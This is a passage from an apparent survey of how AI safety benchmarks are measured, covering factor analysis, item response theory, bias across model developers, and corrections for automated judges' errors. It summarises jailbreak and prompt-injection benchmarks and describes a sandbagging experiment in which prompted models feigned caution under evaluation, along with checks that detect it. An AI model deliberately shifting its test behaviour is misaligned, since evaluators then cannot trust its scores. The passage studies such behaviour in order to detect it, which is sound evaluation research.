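The jailbreak and harmful-request benchmarks pass both tests here because their scores agree with each other and correlate only weakly with reasoning. WMDP behaves differently because it tests dangerous knowledge in fields such as biology and counts failing to supply it as safe, so a model can score well by knowing very little.

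A single benchmark can also measure more than one trait. HarmBench's questions about copyright, such as requests for song lyrics, were much less related to the safety dimension than its other questions were. This fits the finding in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter et al., 2026) that HarmBench alone needs more than one dimension. XSTest, which has both safe and unsafe prompts, divided almost evenly between reasoning and safety. The harmless prompts in WildJailbreak also leaned towards reasoning, perhaps because recognizing that an alarming request is harmless takes some understanding.

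Ai2 warns that a different mix of benchmarks could produce different dimensions. Its set included six reasoning tests, so a reasoning dimension was bound to be prominent. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues included no such tests, so none of their factors could be identified as reasoning, even if reasoning influences some of them. Ai2's models also all date from March 2025 or earlier.

### Safety tests for agents

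Capability is harder to separate from safety when a model acts as an agent, using tools to carry out a task over several steps. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compares agent-safety benchmarks on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. R-Judge tests whether a model can correctly label records of other agents' behaviour as safe or unsafe. InjecAgent tests whether an agent obeys malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads. AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. The table shows how far the rankings diverge for four of the 18 models that completed all three benchmarks. Higher scores are safer in every column.

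| Model | R-Judge, harmless records labelled correctly | InjecAgent, attacks resisted | AgentHarm, harmful work not done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.89 |
| o3-mini | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.42 |
| Mistral-Large | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.24 |

The smallest Llama ranks safest of the 18 models on AgentHarm and worst on R-Judge. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so a weak model can score well without refusing anything. It is unclear whether this explains the Llama's score, because the benchmark's main score does not use the separate flag for refusals.

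Wang and colleagues object to treating one benchmark's score as a substitute for another's. They do not regard the disagreement between benchmarks as a fault, since the benchmarks test different behaviour. R-Judge's main score is F1, which a model can match without any judgement as easily here as it could for reasoning traces. A model that called every record unsafe would score 0.690, higher than five of the 21 models with valid output, even though all five could tell safe from unsafe records to some extent.

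To adjust for capability, the researchers removed the part of each ranking that two knowledge tests, MMLU and GPQA, could predict. After this adjustment, the strongest relation between a benchmark and a separate safety outcome was between AgentHarm and resistance to jailbreaks (0.72 across 19 models). This is convergent evidence for a trait of harmful compliance that knowledge does not explain, but the estimate is imprecise. Resampling whole developers instead of single models gives an interval from 0.17 to 0.97.

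The same paper shows how small samples can mislead. R-Judge and AgentHarm seemed to trade off against each other in the first seven models, with a correlation of −0.64, but with 18 models the correlation was 0.02. When the researchers drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. They had too few models for a factor analysis and make no claim about latent traits.

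### The case for a single refusal trait

Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, conclude that safety is mainly one-dimensional. They gave 61 model configurations 315 jailbreak prompts from the MultiJail benchmark, each in ten languages, and collected ten responses to each version, about 1.9 million responses. In their factor analysis, the first factor's eigenvalue, which measures how much variance the factor accounts for, was 7.37 times as large as the second's. They treated a ratio above 3 as enough to assume one trait. They infer that models refuse different kinds of harm through a shared mechanism.

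Differences in the prompts can explain much of the conflict with the three-factor result. MultiJail contains only prompts that are meant to be harmful, and a study that does not test over-refusal or truthfulness cannot find factors for them. On refusing harmful requests, the other studies mostly agree with Zhang and colleagues. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlate at 0.89, and Ai2's jailbreak benchmarks share a dimension. Models could well have one main tendency to refuse harmful requests even if safety as a whole has several parts.

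The choice of models also made a single factor more likely to emerge. The 61 configurations came from only 16 base models in five families, each run at up to four randomness settings. Sixteen configurations were versions of xAI's Grok, whose failure rates reached 28.1%, while no other family exceeded 11.8%. When a quarter of the configurations comply more often with nearly every prompt, almost all prompts correlate with each other, so the first factor may largely measure the difference between Grok and the other families.

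Two features of the method favored finding a single trait. One judge, GPT-5.2, scored every response, so differences between judges could not create extra factors. The researchers also averaged ten responses per prompt, which reduces the noise that hides a common trait. In their simulation of data with exactly one trait, the first component explained 24% of the variance with one response per prompt and 73% with ten. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected only one response per prompt, but their benchmark-level estimates average over hundreds of prompts, so noise affects those estimates less.

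The evidence for one trait was weaker on a second data set, XSafety, where the ratio was 3.31. Zhang and colleagues call that result borderline. Their main model also needs more than one quantity to describe each language model:

P(safe) = σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

Here α is the prompt's discrimination, θ is the model's overall safety, and δ is the model's departure from that level in a particular language. β is the difficulty of the prompt in English, γ is the difficulty of the language, and τ is the difficulty specific to that prompt in that language. τ can reveal faulty translations, such as one that turned a request about hot-wiring a car into one about warming a car.

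Models differ in which languages they fail in most, which would not happen if θ were the only difference between them. Of the 61 configurations, 22 had their highest failure rate in English. Grok complied with 22.0% of the prompts in English and 12.3% in Bengali, while GPT models often did worst in Swahili or Javanese. The "one trait" therefore describes how refusals of different harms correlate, but not how models differ in handling languages.

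### Shorter tests and suspicious patterns

Item response theory has practical uses even if the trait is misnamed. A prompt that most models pass, or that most fail, adds little to a ranking, so a tester can drop it. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, fitted the formula separately to six safety benchmarks and had software choose each prompt based on a model's previous answers. Where this method closely reproduced the full ranking (a correlation above 0.90), it needed at most a fifth of the prompts. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues reproduced the rankings on three benchmarks about as closely, using roughly ten prompts per benchmark.

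A shortened test has every fault of the full one, including any in its scorer. Spagliardi and colleagues also decline to validate their benchmarks against each other because, they argue, safety benchmarks target different harms and share no single competence.

They cite as an advantage the method's ability to separate models with near-perfect scores. On a set of 1,000 prompts from Anthropic, 67 of 77 models scored above 95%, but their estimates of θ ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. One of these models scored 95.7%, failing about 43 prompts, and another scored 99.9%, failing one. The second model's estimate depends heavily on a single response, and one error by the scorer could change it substantially.

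Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used the fitted formula to look for sandbagging, which usually means deliberately underperforming on a test. A system prompt told models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible, which made them look safer than usual. The instruction applied to every prompt, to prompts in the model's weakest category of harm, or only when a trigger phrase appeared.

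One check measures how improbable a model's pattern of passes and failures is, given its estimated θ. Passing hard prompts but failing easy ones, for example, is improbable. With the threshold set to flag 10% of ordinary models, the check caught 90% of the runs in which the model was cautious in one category and 97% of those with a trigger phrase. It caught only 35% of the runs in which the model was cautious throughout, because such a model resembles one that is simply stricter. Comparing θ with an earlier estimate for the same model caught 84% of these consistently cautious runs.

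The first check assumes that the benchmark measures a single trait. A model trained to be strict about weapons and relaxed about insults would also have an improbable pattern, without any deception. A flag is therefore a reason to read the responses. The experiment also used models that followed an instruction, and a model trained to evade the check might be harder to catch.

### Few models, many of them related

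Human tests usually have thousands of unrelated test takers. The factor analysis by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues had 134 models, and 36 of the original 192 came from Alibaba's Qwen family. Related models share training data and methods, so they tend to fail on the same prompts. Even large samples can contain many duplicates and related models. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026), an audit of a knowledge test, used 1,000 models from a public leaderboard, of which 869 were distinct, and these came from 50 combinations of base family and size.

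This makes the published correlations less certain than they look. AdvBench and Health-ORSC, the two benchmarks behind "contextual harm", correlate at 0.58. With 134 independent models, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.46 to 0.68. If the models provide only as much information as 30 independent ones, it runs from 0.28 to 0.78. Desai and colleagues allowed for this by resampling whole model families when computing their confidence intervals, but most of these studies do not.

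The estimates for single prompts are more fragile. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, simulated answers under 18,000 conditions based on six language model benchmarks and tested four estimation tools. Classical methods could become infeasible on large benchmarks. The methods that could handle them gave unreliable rankings and item estimates when there were few models or when the models' abilities did not follow a bell curve. Safety data often have both problems, since most well-trained models cluster near the top.

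Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found this problem in their own results. They split their models into two halves, fitted the formula to each, and checked whether the 25 most discriminating AdvBench prompts in one half also discriminated well in the other. On average, these prompts kept only 28% of their discrimination. Adding prior assumptions that rule out extreme values raised this to 68%. The broad result that refusal tests rank models alike is much more reliable than any claim about a particular prompt, because it depends on hundreds of prompts.

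### Tendencies that can be too strong

Item response theory grew out of tests of ability, where more is always better. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, argue that this is the wrong shape for a tendency such as caution, because a model can have too much of it as well as too little. They give each item a lower limit *l* and an upper limit *u*:

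P(pass) = A × σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ))

The constant A scales the curve so that it peaks at 1 halfway between the limits. If the upper limit is infinite, the formula reduces to the ordinary one. The researchers tested the formula on tendencies such as risk aversion and a preference for red over blue, but have not applied it to refusals.

Refusals would be a natural application. Let θ be a model's strictness. A plainly harmful request has only a lower limit on θ, since no amount of strictness is too much for it. A harmless request has only an upper limit. A borderline request, for which the best response is a safe overview, has both. The table uses *a* = 2, with limits at 0 for the harmful and harmless requests and at −1 and 1 for the borderline one.

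| Strictness θ | Passes harmful request | Passes harmless request | Passes borderline request |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2% | 98% | 15% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| 2 | 98% | 2% | 15% |

One tendency produces all three columns. The first two have a correlation of −1, so a factor analysis would correctly treat them as a single factor with one column reversed. The third has a correlation of 0 with both, so the analysis would assign it to a separate trait. As developers move from plain refusals towards safe completions, benchmarks will need more borderline requests of this kind. An analysis that assumes more of a trait is always better could then count more traits than the models have.

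## Whether scores can be compared across model families

A benchmark table usually lists models from several developers in one column, and readers take the model with the better score to be the safer one. This is justified only if the score means the same thing for every model. Correlations between benchmarks are poor evidence of this, because a benchmark could rank OpenAI's models correctly among themselves, and Anthropic's too, while consistently favouring one company's models over the other's.

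### Measurement invariance and its levels

The psychologist William Meredith gave the standard definition of measurement invariance in 1993. A test is invariant if the distribution of scores among test takers with the same level of the trait does not depend on their group:

P(scores | trait, group) = P(scores | trait)

Invariance doesn't require groups to have the same average score. If one company's models actually refuse dangerous requests more often than another's, they should score higher. Invariance fails when equally strict models from two companies have different expected scores.

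Researchers often test for invariance with a simple equation for each item:

score = intercept + loading × trait + noise

They distinguish several levels, each of which adds a condition to the one before:

- configural invariance, where the same items measure the same traits in every group;
- metric invariance, where the loadings are equal, so a given increase in the trait raises the score equally in every group;
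- strong invariance, where the intercepts are equal too, so models with the same trait level have the same expected score;
- strict invariance, where the amount of noise is also equal.

Suppose a judge grades harm from 1 to 5 and adds 0.4 to the score of every response from one developer because of that developer's phrasing. The loadings are unaffected, so the developer can still compare its new model with its old one. But strong invariance fails, and any comparison with a competitor's model is off by 0.4.

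Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, argue mainly against giving personality and intelligence tests to language models. They add that even between two language models, we can't assume invariance, meaning that a test measures the same trait in both, because developers fine-tune them on different data. Their example is MMLU, a knowledge test with 1,763 law questions and 303 chemistry questions. Training a model on law would raise its average score considerably without making it more intelligent in general. Similarly, training a model on prompts resembling a safety benchmark's largest category would raise its harmlessness score without making it more harmless in general. Sühr and colleagues accept that a leaderboard can rank models on a fixed set of questions, but they object to treating the ranking as a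 measurement of a trait.

### Saturated benchmarks

Stewart and colleagues conducted the most direct test of invariance in a safety benchmark, using published results from 81 models on HELM Safety, a Stanford University suite that averages scores from five benchmarks. Four of the five could plausibly measure a tendency to refuse harmful requests, but three of those were saturated, meaning that nearly every model passed nearly every prompt. Average pass rates were between 92% and 94% on SimpleSafetyTests, the harmful part of XSTest and a set of Anthropic red-teaming prompts, compared with 67% on HarmBench.

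A saturated benchmark contributes almost the same amount to every model's average. If two models differ by 30 points on HarmBench and tie on the other four benchmarks, their averages differ by only 6 points. Real failures are also rare on a saturated benchmark, so false alarms can make up most of the reported failures.

Saturation depends on the models as well as the prompts. The same three benchmarks might distinguish between weaker models, or show that a new version had lost much of its safety training. But they provide little evidence about which of the leading models in this group is safest.

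### More than one trait in HarmBench

Before comparing developers, Stewart and colleagues checked whether a single trait could explain the HarmBench results. They divided the prompts into 199 direct requests, 99 requests set in a longer context and 100 requests to reproduce copyrighted text. They fitted item response models with either one trait or a separate trait for each type of prompt, and tested how well each model predicted answers that were left out of the fitting. The table gives the log-loss, where lower is better.

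| Formula | One trait | Three traits |
|---|---|---|
| Every prompt discriminates equally | 0.330 | 0.263 |
| Discrimination varies by prompt | 0.470 | 0.258 |
| Discrimination varies, and even weak models sometimes pass | 0.322 | 0.261 |

The best one-trait model had a log-loss of 0.322, and the best three-trait model had a log-loss of 0.258. This means the typical probability that the model gave to the actual outcome rose from about 72% to 77%. The three-trait model did better in all five random divisions of the data.

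The 0.470 looks like an estimation failure. The formula in that row includes the one above it as a special case, so it should have fitted the training data at least as well, but it fitted much worse. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, found that the same software's built-in assumptions outweighed the data when discrimination varied by prompt, and switched to another method. The other two rows show similar gains, so the case against a single trait does not depend on this one.

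Copyright accounts for much of the separation. Scores on direct and contextual requests correlated at 0.785, while copyright scores correlated with them at 0.451 and 0.603. Stewart and colleagues suggest that reproducing a text depends mostly on whether the model memorized it. When they removed the copyright prompts, two traits still predicted better than one, but the log-loss fell only from 0.293 to 0.278. Because this improvement was small and the comparison used the formula that had failed earlier, it is much weaker evidence that direct and contextual requests measure different things.

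### Items that favour one developer

Differential item functioning (DIF) is a failure of invariance in a single item, where models from two groups pass the item at different rates although they are equal on the estimated trait. Stewart and colleagues compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models, which had similar overall pass rates on HarmBench (86.6% and 88.9%).

Their main method, the Mantel–Haenszel test, sorts models into three bands by estimated strictness and compares the two developers within each band. Suppose one prompt produced these results.

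| Band | OpenAI: pass, fail | Anthropic: pass, fail |
|---|---|---|
| Least strict | 2, 5 | 2, 1 |
| Middle | 4, 3 | 3, 1 |
| Strictest | 6, 1 | 4, 0 |

For each band, the test multiplies OpenAI's passes by Anthropic's failures and divides by the number of models in the band. It adds up the three results, then divides by the same sum for OpenAI's failures and Anthropic's passes. The ratio is 0.26, so an OpenAI model's odds of passing are about a quarter of those of a similarly strict Anthropic model. If one Anthropic model in the middle band had failed instead of passing, the ratio would have been 0.49.

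With 398 usable prompts, chance alone will produce some extreme values. Stewart and colleagues therefore simulated 5,000 data sets with no difference between developers and noted the most extreme prompt in each. They flagged a real prompt only if it was more extreme than 95% of these simulated extremes. They also counted how many prompts passed a looser cut-off, set separately for each prompt.

| Models matched on | Flagged, strict cut-off | Flagged, looser cut-off |
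|---|---|---|
| One overall HarmBench score | 13 | 94 |
| Score on the same type of prompt | 1 | 50 |

The number of flags fell from 13 to one when models were matched within each type of prompt instead of on a single score. Stewart and colleagues take this as a sign that the single score creates apparent developer differences by mixing unlike prompts. The change is smaller at the looser cut-off, where chance would flag about 20 of the 398 prompts and the finer matching still leaves more than twice that many. Those flags are not independent, since models that fail one prompt tend to fail similar ones, but they are a reason not to treat the developer differences as resolved.

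Some of the original 13 flags may also come from poor matching. Stewart and colleagues' main formula allowed discrimination to vary, but its one-trait version fit badly. If they used that version to estimate overall strictness, they may have compared models that were not equally strict.

### Why fewer flags do not prove fairness

This test can miss a real difference between developers. Suppose Anthropic's models refuse every kind of copyright request more often than OpenAI's models of the same overall strictness. If each model has a single score, the copyright prompts will look unusually easy for Anthropic's models. If copyright is scored separately, Anthropic's models will have higher copyright scores, but an OpenAI model with the same copyright score will pass each prompt about as often, so the test will show no difference. Stewart and colleagues acknowledge that their finer scores come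 from the same prompts they are testing and can hide such differences.

DIF analysis compares each item with the others, so it cannot detect a bias that affects all of them equally. If a judge wrongly flags an extra 10% of one developer's harmless responses on every prompt, that developer's models will look less strict overall. The test will then match them with models that really are less strict and flag no prompts. Stewart and colleagues compared closed models with open ones, and the strict cut-off flagged no prompts, but for the same reason this is only mildly reassuring. The pass rate was 77.6% for closed models and 50.7% for open ones, and the test cannot measure how much of that gap reflects the scorer.

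Anchoring the comparison on items that behave the same in both groups can reduce the problem. Dhar and colleagues did this for translated tests of mathematics and knowledge, treating each language as a group. They picked the quarter of items whose difficulty ranking changed least across languages, used them to align the scales, and measured how far each remaining item shifted. They therefore did not have to assume that models are equally able in every language. For a safety benchmark, anchors should not be chosen by stability, because a scorer's bias could be equally stable. People would have to confirm that the scorer treats both developers' responses alike on the anchor prompts.

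The main limitation of Stewart and colleagues' study is that its groups of related models are small. The judges, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, were also among the models being graded, and a response passed only if both gave it a perfect grade. If a judge marks down safe but partial answers, this rule turns a small deduction into a failure, which would lower the scores of developers whose models give such answers instead of refusing. The researchers did not repeat the analysis with HarmBench's own classifier, and the newest models in the data are from late 2025.

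The same analysis could compare models with and without long reasoning, but it would also miss any bias common to every prompt. Detecting such a bias requires human labels for each group's responses.

### When a scorer makes different errors on different models

The formula for the measured attack success rate, where α is the true rate of harmful responses, can be written in two ways:

measured ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α) = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × α

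The second version has the same form as the equation for a test item, with FPR as the intercept and TPR − FPR as the loading. If a scorer's FPR is higher for one model family, the intercepts differ and strong invariance fails.

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two models that are equally unsafe. The scorer classifies 80% of each model's responses correctly, but it gives an attack success rate (ASR) of 46% for model A and 60% for model B. For each model, only one pair of false positive and false negative rates fits these figures.

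| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True rate of harmful responses | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Scorer's accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| TPR | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| FPR | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Measured ASR | 0.46 | 0.60 |

Out of 100 responses from model A, the scorer wrongly flags 8 and misses 12, so its count is 4 too low. For model B, it wrongly flags 15 and misses 5, so its count is 10 too high. The scorer is equally accurate on both models, with 20 errors each, but the bias in the ASR depends on the difference between false alarms and misses. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) makes this point for language-model judges and traces it to epidemiology, where researchers have known since the 1950s that a diagnostic test can create a false difference between groups if its errors differ between them.

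Chouldechova and colleagues also mention a real case in which the developers of one jailbreak method noticed that their phrase-matching rules and a GPT-4 judge often misclassified Claude 2.1's distinctive safe responses as harmful. Such mistakes were rare on other models. *A Coin Flip for Safety* likewise found that scorer accuracy varied with the model being attacked.

A scoring system's error rate can also differ between models because the models fail on different subjects. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) checked its scoring system against 600 human-labelled responses from four models. The system missed 33% of successful jailbreaks in biology but only 11.4% in cybersecurity. At those rates, if one model gave 100 harmful answers about biology and another gave 100 about cybersecurity, the system would detect about 67 from the first and 89 from the second. The true error rates may be higher,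 because the researchers re-examined labels only where people and the scoring system disagreed, so cases where both made the same mistake were counted as correct.

Some benchmarks rely on evaluator errors cancelling out when systems are compared. The evaluator in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) missed 16.4% of hazardous responses and flagged 37.9% of safe ones, partly because its developers prioritized avoiding misses. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* warns against treating the unsafe-response rates as precise estimates and instead grades each system against a fixed reference system. This removes errors only to the extent that the evaluator makes them equally often on both systems. At these error rates, doubling the true rate of hazardous responses from 5% to 10% raises the measured rate by only 2.3 points, from 40.2% to 42.5%. If the evaluator flagged 43% of one system's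 safe responses instead of 37.9%, that system's measured rate would rise by almost 5 points with no change in its true rate.

### Correcting the score

Rearranging the formula gives an estimate of the true rate:

α = (measured ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on screening tests. In the example by Chouldechova and colleagues, it gives the true rate for each model when used with that model's own error rates. Model A's rate is (0.46 − 0.16) / 0.60, or 0.50, and model B's is (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60, also 0.50.

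A tester who validates the scorer on a mixture of responses from both models gets pooled rates instead, a TPR of 0.83 and an FPR of 0.23. The corrected rates are then 0.38 for model A and 0.62 for model B, so the correction widens a false gap from 14 points to 23. Using the same error rates for both models always widens the gap, because it divides the measured gap by TPR − FPR, which is less than 1 for any imperfect scorer. If the scorer does better than chance, a shared correction cannot change which model ranks first.

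*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows this happening with real judges. Two judges graded answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to questions with known answers, so each model's true accuracy could be calculated. In biology, Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen. The table gives the estimates of Gemma's lead with Mistral Large as the judge.

| Method | Estimated lead for Gemma | 95% interval |
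|---|---|---|
| Raw judge labels | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Formula, shared error rates | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Formula, separate error rates | −0.2 points | −63.5 to 52.8 |

The correction gave a wrong result with little uncertainty when it used shared error rates. Using separate error rates made the result too uncertain to be useful, because Mistral's judgments barely distinguished Gemma's correct answers from its incorrect ones (TPR − FPR was 0.09, compared with 0.38 for Qwen).

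Fiedler recommends checking whether TPR − FPR differs between models before correcting their scores with shared error rates, and describes this check as necessary but not sufficient. In the example by Chouldechova and colleagues, TPR − FPR is 0.60 for both models, so the check would not reveal a problem. The false gap comes entirely from the false positive rates, which a tester has to compare separately. In mathematics, Fiedler's check also did not clearly indicate a problem, but the shared correction with the same judge put Gemma 8.9 points behind when it was actually 0.3 points ahead.

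If nobody has measured a judge's error rates on a particular model, a tester can still report a range of possible true rates. Suppose earlier studies suggest that the TPR is between 0.76 and 0.90 and the FPR between 0.16 and 0.30. If two models have measured ASRs of 0.46 and 0.60, the true rate could be anywhere from 0.27 to 0.50 for the first and from 0.50 to 0.73 for the second. The ranges meet at 0.50, so the models could be equally unsafe. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) recommends this approach for agents, whose long records of actions can affect a judge's error rates. It advises correcting a score only where the validation data cover the agent, and otherwise reporting a range of scores and of possible ranks. The paper does not test the method on real agents with live judges.

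*ScopeBench* (2026) tests whether agents stay within the limits set for a task. Its main results combine violations that software can verify with the judge's unadjusted labels. It reports the corrected rate separately to test how much the conclusions depend on the judge's errors.

### Multiplying by precision

*A Coin Flip for Safety* and Gao recommend a simpler correction: multiplying the ASR by the scorer's precision. The result estimates the share of responses that are both flagged and harmful, which equals TPR × α. Even when the precision is correct, this estimate leaves out harmful responses the scorer missed. Gao acknowledges this and recommends the method for scorers that flag too many responses.

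Using a precision measured on a different set of responses causes a more serious problem. In Gao's data, where 45% of responses were harmful, the HarmBench classifier had a precision of 0.835, a TPR of 0.974 and an FPR of about 0.16. The table shows both corrections applied to several possible scores.

| Reported ASR | Corrected by the formula | Multiplied by 0.835 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
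| 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.13 |

The two methods agree when the share of harmful responses is close to that in the validation data, and diverge as models get safer. At a reported ASR of 0.30, the classifier's precision would be only about 0.56. Multiplying by precision also understates differences between models. If two models have reported rates of 0.30 and 0.20, the first model's estimated rate is 1.5 times the second's under this method, but 3.5 times under the formula.

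*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) confirmed this pattern in a simulation that kept the true rate at 50% and varied the share of positive cases in the validation data from 25% to 75%. Corrections that relied on precision became biased, but the formula did not. However, the simulation assumed that the judge's TPR and FPR stayed the same. The formula also fails if those rates change because the new responses are harder to judge.

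Multiplying the flagged rate by precision is more defensible if people have labelled a random sample of flagged responses from the same model under the same attack. The result then estimates a lower bound on the true rate, and nobody has to label unflagged responses. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) points out that stopping an attack when one scorer reports success affects which responses a second scorer receives. Error rates measured on ordinary responses may not apply to these.

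### How many human labels each model needs

The formula treats the TPR and FPR as known, but in practice they come from a limited number of human labels. Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance of the corrected rate. In the terms used here, it is

[ASR(1 − ASR)/n + (1 − α)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀ + α² × TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁] / (TPR − FPR)²

Here *n* is the number of responses the scorer graded, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the numbers of harmless and harmful responses that people labelled to measure its errors. Because scoring is automated, *n* can be very large, so most of the uncertainty comes from the labelled samples. The final division by TPR − FPR increases that uncertainty, multiplying the variance by 2.8 if TPR − FPR is 0.60.

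For a well-trained model, α is small and the harmless labels matter most. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with about ten labels of each kind, roughly estimating the error rates from them, and using those estimates to divide the remaining labels. With a true rate of 5%, a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.05, their rule gives about seven harmless responses for every harmful one.

Lee and colleagues say about 200 labels are enough for a confidence interval less than 10 points wide. That figure comes from a favourable example where the corrected rate is exactly zero and their method cuts off the part of the interval below zero. If the same judge had flagged 50% of responses instead of 30%, 200 labels would have given an interval about 21 points wide. In their tests on real comparisons between chatbots, intervals averaged 18 to 27 points wide.

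If people are going to label responses anyway, they could estimate the harmful rate directly from those labels and ignore the judge. Lee and colleagues calculated when correcting the judge's scores gives a better estimate than this. For a judge that is equally accurate on harmful and harmless responses, correction can be better only if that accuracy is above about 85%. At 90%, it is better only when the true rate is between 17% and 83%. When the true rate is 5%, as it might be for a well-trained model, the judge needs to be about 96% accurate. None of the seven judges they tested on the chatbot comparisons was good enough for correction to be better, though one was on an easier benchmark.

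A third method combines the two. It starts with the harmful rate that people find in a random sample of the model's responses, then adjusts it using the judge's labels:

estimate = human rate in the sample + *w* × (judge's rate on all responses − judge's rate in the sample)

Suppose people call 6% of a sample harmful, and the judge flags 12% of that sample but only 10% of all the model's responses. The sample was probably a little more harmful than usual. With a weight *w* of 0.5 on that two-point difference, the estimate falls from 6% to 5%. This method, called PPI++, sets *w* to minimize the variance of the estimate. If the judge is useless, *w* goes to zero and the estimate uses only the human labels. Fiedler reports that *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) found PPI++ more efficient than the Rogan–Gladen formula. In Fiedler's biology comparison, PPI++ was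 also the only method to get the sign of the difference right, although it put Gemma's lead at about 14 points instead of 4.8.

The following table shows how many randomly chosen responses people would need to label for each of two models to estimate the difference between their true rates with a 95% margin. It assumes that the judge has a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.05 on both models, that it has graded a very large number of responses, and that the tester estimates its error rates separately for each model.

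| Method | True rates near 5%, margin of ±2 points | True rates near 50%, margin of ±5 points |
|---|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen formula | 1,320 | 290 |
| Human labels alone | 910 | 770 |
| PPI++ | 540 | 210 |

These numbers are minimums because they assume independent responses and error-free human labels. Comparing the models on the same prompts could reduce them somewhat. The formula works well for models that often give harmful responses, such as those under a strong attack, but for well-trained models it requires more human labels than scoring the responses without the judge.

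The formula can give impossible results when there are too few labels. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used it to correct the rates at which recommendation systems suggested films that were in the catalogue. One error rate was estimated from only three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative.

When a judge flags nothing, researchers can still put an upper limit on the true rate if they have already measured the judge's TPR on similar responses. For example, if a judge catches 20% of harmful responses and flags none out of 1,000, the result suggests, with 95% confidence, that the true rate is below about 1.5%. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of customer-service agents that handle transactions, argues that no correction can recover the true rate when the judge flags nothing, which is too strong in such cases. But if the model fails in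 a way the judge never recognizes, the judge's TPR on those failures is zero and the true rate could be anything.

Most published validations are too small for these comparisons. *AI Security Leaderboard* has 600 labels, an average of 150 for each of its four models. With the judge assumed in the table and true rates near 5%, 150 randomly chosen labels per model would give a margin of about ±4 points using PPI++ and ±6 using the formula. A tester could not reliably distinguish a model that gives harmful responses 4% of the time from one that gives them 7% of the time.

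## Whether scores predict harm outside the benchmark

A scorer could treat every developer's models alike and still produce scores unrelated to real harm. Criterion evidence addresses this by relating test scores to an outcome measured independently of the test. Universities check admissions tests this way, by comparing applicants' scores with their later grades. If a harmlessness score is valid in this sense, models with better scores should do less harm once people use them.

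### Outcomes a score could predict

One outcome that harmlessness scores could predict is whether a model's answers bring someone closer to causing harm. Testing this directly would mean following the model's instructions, which is often illegal or dangerous. Judging the instructions without following them takes an expert. An answer also adds little danger if the person could have found the same information with a search engine.

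Benchmark scores could also be compared with the rate of policy violations in real traffic. Outside evaluators generally can't measure this rate because, as OpenAI acknowledges, user conversations are private. A developer can measure it, but only by running an automated scorer over a very large number of conversations, so the measured rate has scoring errors of its own.

Recorded incidents, such as crimes in which a chatbot helped, are the evidence closest to actual harm, but they are rare, offenders have no reason to report them, and their number depends on how many people use a model. No published study appears to relate benchmark harmlessness scores to incidents, although, as Yu and colleagues complain, benchmark developers often treat refusal rates as real-world outcomes.

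### Whether flagged answers would help anyone

In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce a jailbreak with a published success rate of 43% against GPT-4 and got mostly vacuous or incoherent answers. They also compared automated scorers, including a new one of their own, with human judgement. They used 17 jailbreaks, 60 harmful prompts and four models to generate responses. One model had lost its safety training, which ensured that some answers would be harmful. Five hired labellers graded how far the jailbreak had worked in each response. The researchers took the median grade for each of 1,361 responses and converted it to a scale from 0 to 1.

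| Scorer | Average score minus human grade | Rank correlation with humans on which jailbreaks work best |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase matching | +0.48 | −0.39 |
| Judge asked whether the model refused | +0.35 | −0.29 |
| GPT-4 judge, graded scale | +0.21 | 0.16 |
| HarmBench classifier | +0.01 | 0.82 |
| StrongREJECT judge | +0.01 | 0.85 |

The scorers that looked only for refusals exaggerated the harm most and tended to rank the jailbreaks in the wrong order. Souly and colleagues traced this to the jailbreaks' effect on answer quality. When they applied 37 jailbreaks to the model without safety training, which answered harmful requests even without a jailbreak, the ones that best prevented refusals in other models tended to make its answers worse.

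Their own judge therefore grades usefulness as well as willingness:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

"Refused" is 0 or 1, and the other two grades run from 0 to 1. An answer that complies but is vague and unconvincing scores 0, the same as a refusal.

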